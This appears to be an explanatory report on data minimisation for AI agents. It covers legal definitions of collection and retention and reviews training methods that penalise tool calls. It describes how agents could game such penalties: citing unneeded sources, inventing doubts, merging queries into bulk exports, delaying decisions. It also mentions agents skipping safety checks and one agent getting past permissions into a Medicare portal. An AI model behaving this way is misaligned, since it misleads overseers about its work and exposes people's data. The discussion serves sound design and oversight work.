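A rule about collecting too much has to define when collection happens. For decades, the US military's definition depended on use. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD 5240.1-R* (1982), which applied to the NSA and other military intelligence agencies, information counted as collected "only when it has been received for use by an employee". Data acquired electronically counted only once someone had processed it "into intelligible form". Under this definition, an agency could store large amounts of unprocessed data about Americans without having collected any of it. The Intercept (2014) published an intelligence handbook that warned employees that this definition differed from ordinary usage. It contrasted the definition with one in an Army dictionary, which described collection as the process of gathering information.

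The Department of Defense replaced this definition in its *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2016). The department's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that collection now occurs "upon receipt", so information counts as collected before anyone evaluates it. The definition matters because the manual's protections apply once information is "collected", according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's account of the change.

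The new rules' earlier starting point did not mean faster deletion. The old rules had a 90-day limit, but an agency could hold information for longer before evaluating it for use. The new rules generally allow up to five years for evaluation. If an agency incidentally collects an American's information while targeting someone believed to be abroad, it may have up to 25 years. After that, the agency must delete the information unless the information meets the standard for permanent retention or a senior official extends the period.

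If the same definitions applied to an AI agent, an archive that it downloaded but never opened would count as collected under the 2016 rule but arguably not under the 1982 one. If a penalty were based on the older definition, an agent could stockpile any number of files without incurring it, as long as it never opened them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines processing personal data to include collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it, so an agent that gathers personal data and then discards it has still processed it. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* notes that the GDPR prohibits any processing without one of six lawful bases, such as consent. The data must also be limited to what is necessary for the purpose. An organisation therefore can't defend exporting more personal data than necessary by showing that its agent ignored most of it.

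The law doesn't require every item to prove useful. An agent that searches a sanctions list and finds nothing may have processed exactly what its purpose required. Necessity, like the information's value before the search and the minimum scope, depends on what the task needed, whatever the search finds.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Its January report on AI agents, as summarised by Gupte (2026) in *ICO Tech Futures Report*, warns that organisations may be tempted to define purposes too broadly and give agents too much access when tasks are open-ended. An organisation should have a clear purpose, a justifiable reason for the agent to process each kind of information, and technical controls that restrict the agent to what its tasks need. If an agent comes across especially sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation needs an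 additional legal condition for processing it, even if the agent wasn't looking for it. This would apply to the clinic bills among the 9,000 invoices.

The January report is not formal guidance, and the ICO does not plan to publish any until spring 2027. In the meantime, Malcolm (2026), writing for the regulator in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*, says that companies must build privacy into agents from the start and be able to show that they comply. Malcolm also advises users to limit an agent's access at first and to look for ways to switch off, edit or delete its memory. It is still unsettled how many of an agent's checks and fruitless searches count as "necessary".

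### What "discarded" means for an agent

The definition of discarded information doesn't specify where the information is now. An agent's software can hold it in several places, and leaving it out of the answer doesn't remove it from any of them.

| What happened to the information | Who or what can still use it |
|---|---|
| The agent left it out of its answer, but it remains in the working context | The agent in its next steps, and anyone who can question it |
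| It has left the context, but a file or run log contains it | Later agents, staff and intruders with access |
| The agent saved it to long-term memory | The agent in later tasks, possibly for other users |
| The operator deleted every copy under its control | Nobody at the operator, though outside services may have copies |

PrivacyPeek's follow-up questions got agents to reveal facts they had left out of their answers, so the first row matters in practice. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists keeping irrelevant information out of an agent's reasoning as an unsolved problem in data minimisation.

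Long-term memory extends both the benefits and the risks of keeping information to unforeseen tasks. An agent that remembers a user's allergy can book a more suitable restaurant, but if it recorded the allergy incorrectly, it may repeat the mistake in every later booking. Gupte reports the ICO's concern that inaccurate information in an agent's memory can spread errors widely.

Searching through information can cause it to be kept longer. The NSA had to delete ordinary telephone records after five years, but it could keep records that had come up in a search. Under a newer system, it copied search results into a separate database with no time limit, where analysts could look up any number for a valid foreign intelligence purpose. The NSA could therefore keep the records of someone whose number appeared three steps from a suspect, and who might have no connection to terrorism, longer than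 those of someone who never came up. Agent software can have the same effect if it logs every page the agent opens, including pages the agent rejects as irrelevant.

Deleting everything also prevents a judge from replaying a run or checking what the agent read. One compromise is to keep a lasting record of each query, including the source, fields and number of items, but delete the returned data after a short review period. An auditor could still discover that the agent had exported 9,000 invoices when it needed 14, even after the bank details in them had been deleted.

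### Value for tasks nobody has set

An agent could defend keeping the invoices by pointing to future tasks. Suppose each of the 8,986 unneeded invoices has a 1 in 1,000 chance of providing $50 of value in some later task. Their total expected value is about $449, more than the $400 that the 14 relevant invoices were worth for choosing a supplier. Information is useful for so many goals that an agent could justify almost any large enough collection this way.

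Part of the mistake is crediting the agent's copy with the whole value of the information. The invoices will still be in the accounting system when a later task needs one. If fetching an invoice then costs 10 cents, having a copy in advance saves an expected 90 cents in total. The copy is worth much more only if the original may disappear or a later request would come too late. The main arguments for the NSA's own store of records were likewise that telephone companies might delete old call records and could take days to respond. Such risks have to be shown for the particular source. The case for keeping a copy is stronger for a system log that its owner erases every night than for an accounting archive.

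The judge must also set in advance which decisions count, because a query has no definite value until someone specifies the decision it is meant to inform. If the agent may add decisions afterwards, it can always find one that its data might have helped with.

The telephone programme led to a legal dispute of this kind over Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued in effect that everyone's records were relevant because investigators might find terrorists' calls among them. The Board's majority replied that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the government's reading left "relevant" without limit. Many judges had accepted that reading, and Cook considered it reasonable, so the word "relevant" alone did not settle which future uses could count.

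A workable rule is to count the decisions that belong to the assigned task and any later decisions that the person in charge named before the run. For the agent choosing a supplier, a later decision might be whether to renew the contract next year, which would justify keeping the quotes and references but not the clinic's bills. An assistant that works for one person indefinitely has no single task, but its user can authorise it to remember particular things for particular purposes. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* similarly proposes tying data minimisation to tasks the user has authorised, because companies tend to choose purposes as broad as "improving services".

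This rule will sometimes make an agent discard information that would have been useful. The loss is greatest when the source can't provide the information again. If such losses are common, the person in charge can widen the list of decisions for future runs, and others can see and challenge that change.

### A separate charge for retention

If keeping information is costly in itself, an operator could charge for it separately:

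retention charge = ρ × Σ (sensitivity of item × time held)

ρ sets the overall rate, and the sum covers every item the agent keeps, whether or not it used them. In the intruder example, the risk from holding the invoices was $50 a day. An agent that deleted the export the same day would owe far less than one that kept it for a year, though an unused-information penalty would be the same for both.

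A retention charge would also cover information that the agent used. For example, after checking a supplier's owner against the sanctions list, the agent may no longer need the owner's date of birth. The unused-information penalty doesn't apply to the date, because the agent used it, but keeping it still creates a risk. The charge would still allow an agent to hold a large log briefly while looking for a fault, provided that it deletes the log afterwards.

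The charge for keeping information can't undo what happened when the agent obtained it. Deleting the agent's copy doesn't delete one held by an outside company that runs the model. The charge would also be very small for an agent that broke into a restricted portal, read the files and erased its copies at once. And the charge doesn't reassure people who can't verify the deletion.

Counting stored information against an agent may also shift the storage elsewhere. Brand opposed making telephone companies hold the calling records in place of the NSA, because a legal duty to keep them could make the records available for many purposes besides national security. An agent's operator could similarly lower the agent's count by having another service store the data. The count therefore has to include copies that others keep at the agent's request, and someone other than the agent has to confirm that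 those copies have been deleted.

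## Charging an agent for unused information in training

If the charge is the same for every query, the formula for the unused-information penalty becomes

reward = task score − λ × (number of queries judged unused)

where λ is the charge, in the same units as the task score. What the agent learns depends on the judge's standard of use and on the size of the charge.

### What each standard encourages

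Suppose the judge counts a query as unused whenever the answer didn't change the action. In the backup example, the perfect check passes 95% of the time, so it costs the agent 0.95λ on average. The agent expects 9.5 − 0.95λ if it checks and 4.5 if it doesn't, so checking pays only while

λ < 5 / 0.95 ≈ 5.26

Above that charge, the agent stops checking, and one task in twenty ends in a loss of 100. At a charge of 6, for example, an agent that checks gets an average reward of 3.8 and one that doesn't gets 4.5, although the company gains 9.5 from the first and 4.5 from the second.

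For any query, the limit on the charge is the query's expected value before the answer is known, divided by the chance that the answer changes nothing. For the sample restore this is 3.55 / 0.86, or about 4.13, so as the charge rises, an agent would give up this less reliable check first. The limit also falls as the danger becomes rarer. Even a charge of 1 on a task that earns 10 would stop an agent from running perfect checks if fewer than about one backup in a hundred were broken.

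These limits assume that the training algorithm doesn't rescale rewards. Many of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group faces the same sound backup, the charge may be the only difference in reward between attempts that checked it and attempts that didn't. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes a charge of 0.1 count as much as a charge of 5. If the backup is broken, the same division shrinks the loss of 100. Nineteen tasks in twenty would push the agent towards skipping the check, each about as strongly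 as the twentieth pushes it towards checking, so the agent could learn to skip at any charge above zero. This is inferred from the formula, not observed, and other differences between attempts would weaken the effect. A developer can avoid it by leaving out the division.

If training charges the agent only for queries whose value beforehand is below 0.5, the perfect check (5) and the sample restore (3.55) incur no charge, whatever they find. The size check (0) and the mail archive (0.0001) are charged, and because they are worth so little, even a small charge is enough to stop the agent from making these queries.

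| Judge's standard | Backup check that passes | Mail archive with no warning in it | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer appears in the final action | Charged unless mentioned | Charged unless mentioned | Mentioning everything |
| The answer changed the action | Charged | Charged | Skipping checks for rare dangers |
| Some possible answer could have changed the action | Free | Free | Reading without limit |
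| The value beforehand was above a cutoff | Free | Charged | Checking the backup and leaving the mail alone |

The judge has to estimate the value beforehand, and will make errors. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge wrongly charges the perfect check in a random 10% of runs. The agent loses 0.1 on average for a check worth 5, so it keeps checking. A consistent error is more dangerous. If the judge estimates that only one backup in a thousand is broken, it will value the check at 0.1 and charge for it every time. The agent would still check at a charge of 1, but not at a charge of 6. If training uses the rewards as given, an agent drops a wrongly charged query only if the query is worth less than the charge, so a small λ also limits the damage.

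Some errors hardly matter because the agent has another way to check. The backup's status file was worth 0.78 or 0.02, depending on how often broken backups finish cleanly, but an agent that skips the file can still run the restore test. The serious errors concern rare and severe failures, which are also the hardest to estimate because past runs contain so few of them. When the judge has a range of estimates, it can reduce this risk by charging the agent only if even the highest estimate is below the cutoff.

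### Agents that stopped using tools

Researchers have mostly tested charges on tool calls, such as web searches and short programs, to save money and time without losing accuracy. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC). It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that falls as the agent makes more calls. One version compares the number of calls with the fewest that led to a correct answer on the same question. A wrong answer earns no reward, however few calls the agent made. When the researchers added the factor to the reward instead of multiplying, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

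On one set of factual questions, OTC cut a 7-billion-parameter model's searches from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, and accuracy hardly changed (44.9% before, 44.6% after). A smaller model trained the same way went from 1.74 searches to 1.01, but its accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a strong penalty early in training can discourage an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help. They make this argument about OTC but did not include OTC in their own comparisons. Other researchers provide the evidence:

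- Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, trained models of three sizes with their own version of OTC. After step 300, the largest, with 27 billion parameters, made only 0.01 calls per run. The two smaller ones did not collapse in this way.
- Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, applied a fixed penalty to searches. Accuracy was lower than with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.
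- Chen, Zong and colleagues found that OTC lowered a model's accuracy on questions requiring several searches from 45.4% to 41.3%. On questions that usually need one search, accuracy barely moved (55.0% and 54.9%).
- *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model for scientific images whose tool score was perfect when it used no tools. The model learned never to use one. The developers then gave no points for zero calls, full points for one, and fewer for each call after that.

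Some of the evidence that penalizing tool calls does harm is weaker than it looks. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered accuracy by 14.2%. That matches the relative drop in Wang, Qian and colleagues' own result on a mathematics contest, where the score fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. The contest has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem. Models can also stop using tools when there is no penalty. In *ParaVT* (2026), a model for answering questions about videos went from 2.5 tool calls to none within seven training steps, before the researchers had added any penalty. So when a model stops using tools during training with a penalty, the penalty may not be the cause.

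### Charging only the surplus

Later methods try not to penalize the calls that an agent needs. *LightSearcher*, by Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), records the fewest searches that have produced a correct answer to each question. A correct run earns up to 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for economy. The economy score shrinks by about half for each search beyond the recorded minimum, and a wrong answer earns nothing for economy.

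SAAS has the model attempt each question with and without access to search. If at least two attempts succeed without search, it penalizes every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes searches beyond the smallest number that worked. If the comparison is inconclusive, it applies no penalty. Penalties apply only to fully correct answers and start only once accuracy has stopped improving. When Tang and colleagues applied penalties from the start, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, which supports the warning about early penalties.

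The method in *Learning When Not to Act*, called EAPO, reduces the charge on questions that most attempts get wrong. At least two of the sixteen attempts at each question must use no tools.

AKBE, the method of Chen, Zong and colleagues, also compares attempts with and without tools, but does not charge the agent. It has the model imitate a successful run without tools if the model can answer without them, and otherwise the successful run with the fewest calls. When the researchers left out the examples that used tools, calls fell from 2.60 to 2.15 per question, but accuracy fell from 46.9% to 43.6%, lower than with ordinary training.

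The table compares training with and without each method, or with and without the charge alone where researchers isolated its effect. The scores and question sets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Score and calls without it | Score and calls with it |
|---|---|---|
| OTC, tested by Chen, Zong and colleagues | 45.4, 3.16 calls | 41.3, 2.06 calls |
| LightSearcher, charge alone | 51.3, 2.16 calls | 49.3, 1.03 calls |
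| SAAS, compared with an earlier search agent | 41.2, 1.47 calls | 45.8, 1.13 calls |
| EAPO, charge alone | 51.2, 3.49 calls | 54.1, 1.99 calls |
| AKBE | 45.4, 3.16 calls | 46.8, 2.60 calls |

LightSearcher's penalty halved the number of searches but lowered the score by two points. The complete method, which also gives the model written advice drawn from its earlier runs, scored 54.1 with an average of 1.62 searches. LightSearcher reports that without the advice, the model became too reluctant to search.

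All five methods would have trouble with the backup check. They compare a run with others that succeeded using fewer calls, and when the backup is sound, a run that skips the check succeeds. OTC and LightSearcher would treat the check as surplus. SAAS would classify the task as one that needs no search, and EAPO would apply nearly its full penalty because almost every attempt succeeds. AKBE would use the run without a check as the example to imitate. In the one task in twenty where the backup is broken, the methods would favour checking, but the agent can't tell which kind of task it has until it checks. Factual questions are easier because a model may be able to predict, to some extent, whether it can answer without searching.

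LightSearcher's formula shows how large the effect could be. If the score is 1 for handling the backup correctly and 0 for destroying the database, an agent that never checks averages 0.95. One that always checks scores about 0.74 when the backup is sound and 1 when it is broken, for an average of 0.75. Training would favour checking only if more than about 21% of backups were broken. The formula was designed for answering questions, where one wrong answer is about as bad as another. With a score of 0 or 1, a wrong date and a lost database both get 0.

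### Charging calls that a judge finds unnecessary

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model judge each tool call. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which typically need web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which typically need a calculator program. Every factual question carried a meaningless tag, such as a line resembling a web index number. They then put the same tag on new mathematics problems.

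On simple word problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. The researchers then repeated the training with a charge of 0.5 for each call that GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, considered unnecessary. The search rate fell to 0.2% with or without the tag, and accuracy on the tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. They trained one small model for 30 steps and ran each condition once, so the exact figures could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

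The judge saw the question and the proposed call but not the result, so it couldn't penalize a call for finding nothing. But its instructions defined a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and listed "double-checking" as unnecessary. A judge following them would probably penalize the backup check. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, so a call the judge considered unnecessary was worth making only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. For tasks with serious risks, a developer would need to rewrite the definition and lower the penalty.

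### Gathering information for its own sake

These experiments measure accuracy and the number of calls an agent makes on tasks such as factual questions and mathematics problems. They provide little evidence about whether agents come to value information itself, and a count of calls doesn't show whether an agent took 14 records or 9,000 in one request.

Two studies support the worry that rewarding only correct answers leaves excess reading unchecked. When Tang and colleagues trained an agent that way, it was searching in almost every run by step 50, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. But searching had often raised its score, so the later searches may reflect habit or caution. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by models they had not trained and classified 68% of the tool calls as removable. Their judge worked backwards from the answer and counted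 rechecking a confirmed result as removable, so the 68% includes some prudent checks.

The tag experiment comes closest to Thorstad's key-collecting agent. In both cases, training left the agent pursuing a means that no longer served the task. But an agent that searches whenever it sees a tag has learned a false association, which is different from wanting information. A better test for wanting information would be to offer an agent records that cannot help with its task, lower its score for taking them, and see whether it takes and keeps them.

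### Satisfying the charge without changing habits

An agent charged for unused information can gather less of it, or it can make the information look used, even without intending to deceive. The table lists five ways the second could happen.

| What the agent does | Trace in the record | Check that catches it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites material it didn't need | Sources that support nothing in the answer | Delete the source and replay the run | Observed without a charge, predicted with one |
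| Alters its action trivially | Edits to wording or order after each query | Compare actions by meaning | Predicted |
| Merges many requests into one | Fewer queries but more records in each | Compare with the narrowest sufficient request | Fuller queries observed, bulk collection predicted |
| Invents doubts for a query to settle | Stated dangers that never appear | Compare stated probabilities with results over many runs | Predicted |
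| Delays its decision until it has read everything | No stated choice until the end | Stop the run early and ask for an answer | Predicted |

The untrained model in Zhou and colleagues' study often cited search results that had not influenced it, even though it had no reward to gain by doing so. Charging a model for uncited material would give it a reason to do this more.

A trivial change is easy to spot when the agent only rewords a command, but an agent that misstates its original plan is harder to catch. If the agent writes "I will hold off unless the check passes", every successful check appears to change its action, even the worthless size check. The judge should therefore use the probabilities and payoffs to work out the best action without the query, or make the source unavailable and see what the agent does.

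An agent charged per query will naturally tend to merge its queries. In an example from Wang, Qian and colleagues, an agent trained with OTC put more information into each search query, and Ye and colleagues deliberately count calls as removable if the agent could have combined them. Merging is harmless when a search engine returns a few passages at a time. But if an agent needs 14 invoices and would otherwise have to request each one separately, it can replace 14 charges with one by exporting all 9,000.

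Comparing stated probabilities with results exposes invented doubts only if the claimed dangers are fairly common. If an agent claims one chance in a thousand of a disaster, 100 queries will probably find nothing even if the claim is true. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide which rare dangers justify a query.

If the judge penalizes only reading done after the agent settled on a choice, the agent can avoid the penalty by never committing to one. To prevent this, the judge can interrupt the run at intervals and make the agent answer. If the agent gives the same answer after five pages as after forty, in several replays, the other 35 pages probably didn't affect it. The judge must still consider whether any of those pages could have changed the answer, alone or in combination.

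*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a related problem with using a model as a judge. An agent that has to show repeated repair attempts can just run the same test command several times. The remedy is a set of fixed rules that deduct points for patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. The rules never add points, so the agent can't use them to raise its score.

Once a check is part of the reward, the agent may learn to pass it without gathering less unused information. To detect this, a developer can keep some of the checks in the table out of the reward and apply them to a sample of finished runs. If the charge falls but these checks find as much excess as before, the agent has learned to satisfy the judge.

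### Alternatives to a penalty

**A fixed allowance.** The developer can let the agent make a certain number of queries without penalty. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a training reward with the term min(N − n, 0), where n is the number of calls and N the allowance. The term is zero up to N calls and negative beyond. Nobody has to judge whether the agent used the information, and an agent with calls to spare has no reason to skip a backup check. But some tasks need more calls than others. In the search for a fault in eight files, an allowance of four reads would run out before the agent found the fault half the time. Chen, Tang and colleagues point out that a hard limit, which ends the run, also cuts off valid work and can make training unstable. Telling the agent about a limit may not reduce its calls. When Ye and colleagues only stated a budget in the instructions, calls rose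 slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50 per question, and the success rate fell from 40.2% to 35.4%. An allowance also doesn't limit the size of each request.

**A price per record, weighted by sensitivity.** Here the agent pays for everything it reads, used or not:

reward = task score − Σ (price of each record)

Charging for every check is close to penalizing unused information when the check rarely finds anything. For the backup check, a charge of 2 on answers that change nothing averages 1.9, compared with 2 if every check is charged. The advantage of charging for every check is that the developer can base the charge on the burden on other people, without asking what the agent did with the answer. By the earlier estimate, the risk of a leak from the 9,000 invoices came to $50 a day, or about half a cent per invoice. At that rate, the 14 relevant invoices cost 8 cents and the full export costs $50.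 Both are worth $400 to the agent choosing a supplier, so it does better with the 14. The agent also has no reason to cite needlessly or invent doubts, because neither changes the charge.

A penalty for everything an agent reads also falls on necessary reading, but this matters little while the penalty stays close to the real burden, since necessary reading is usually worth far more. A company's restore test on its own machines exposes nobody's records to anyone new, so its penalty can be almost zero. The penalties are hard to set. Reading a bank account number should carry a larger penalty than reading an order for paper, but somebody has to decide how much larger, and express the amount in the same units as the task score. If the penalty is too high, agents will avoid reading, just as they do when the charge for unused information is too high. The problem with rescaled rewards also remains.

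**Narrower permissions** protect sensitive material better than any charge, because an agent can always accept a charge and read anyway. If the agent's account can open only the invoices of the three candidate suppliers, it can't export the rest, whatever it has learned in training. Permissions also cause no side effects in training. But someone has to predict what the task needs, and a mistake can block a useful check. The agent can then ask for wider access and give a reason, which leaves a request for a person to examine. Permissions don't stop the agent from reading more than it needs of what it may open, and they fail if it gets around the barrier, as the agent that entered the Medicare portal did.

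An auditor can examine finished runs and report excess reading to the developer or operator without affecting the agent's reward. The agent then has no incentive to disguise what it read, so its stated plans and citations are likely to be more informative. The auditor can also make allowances that a formula can't, for example when a tool returned data that the agent hadn't requested. But review happens after the agent has read the records, and it takes skilled people's time. It changes the agent's habits only if someone acts on the findings by correcting the tools, the instructions or the next round of training. Many companies use an agent that another company trained. They can't penalize it during training, but they can limit its permissions and review its runs.
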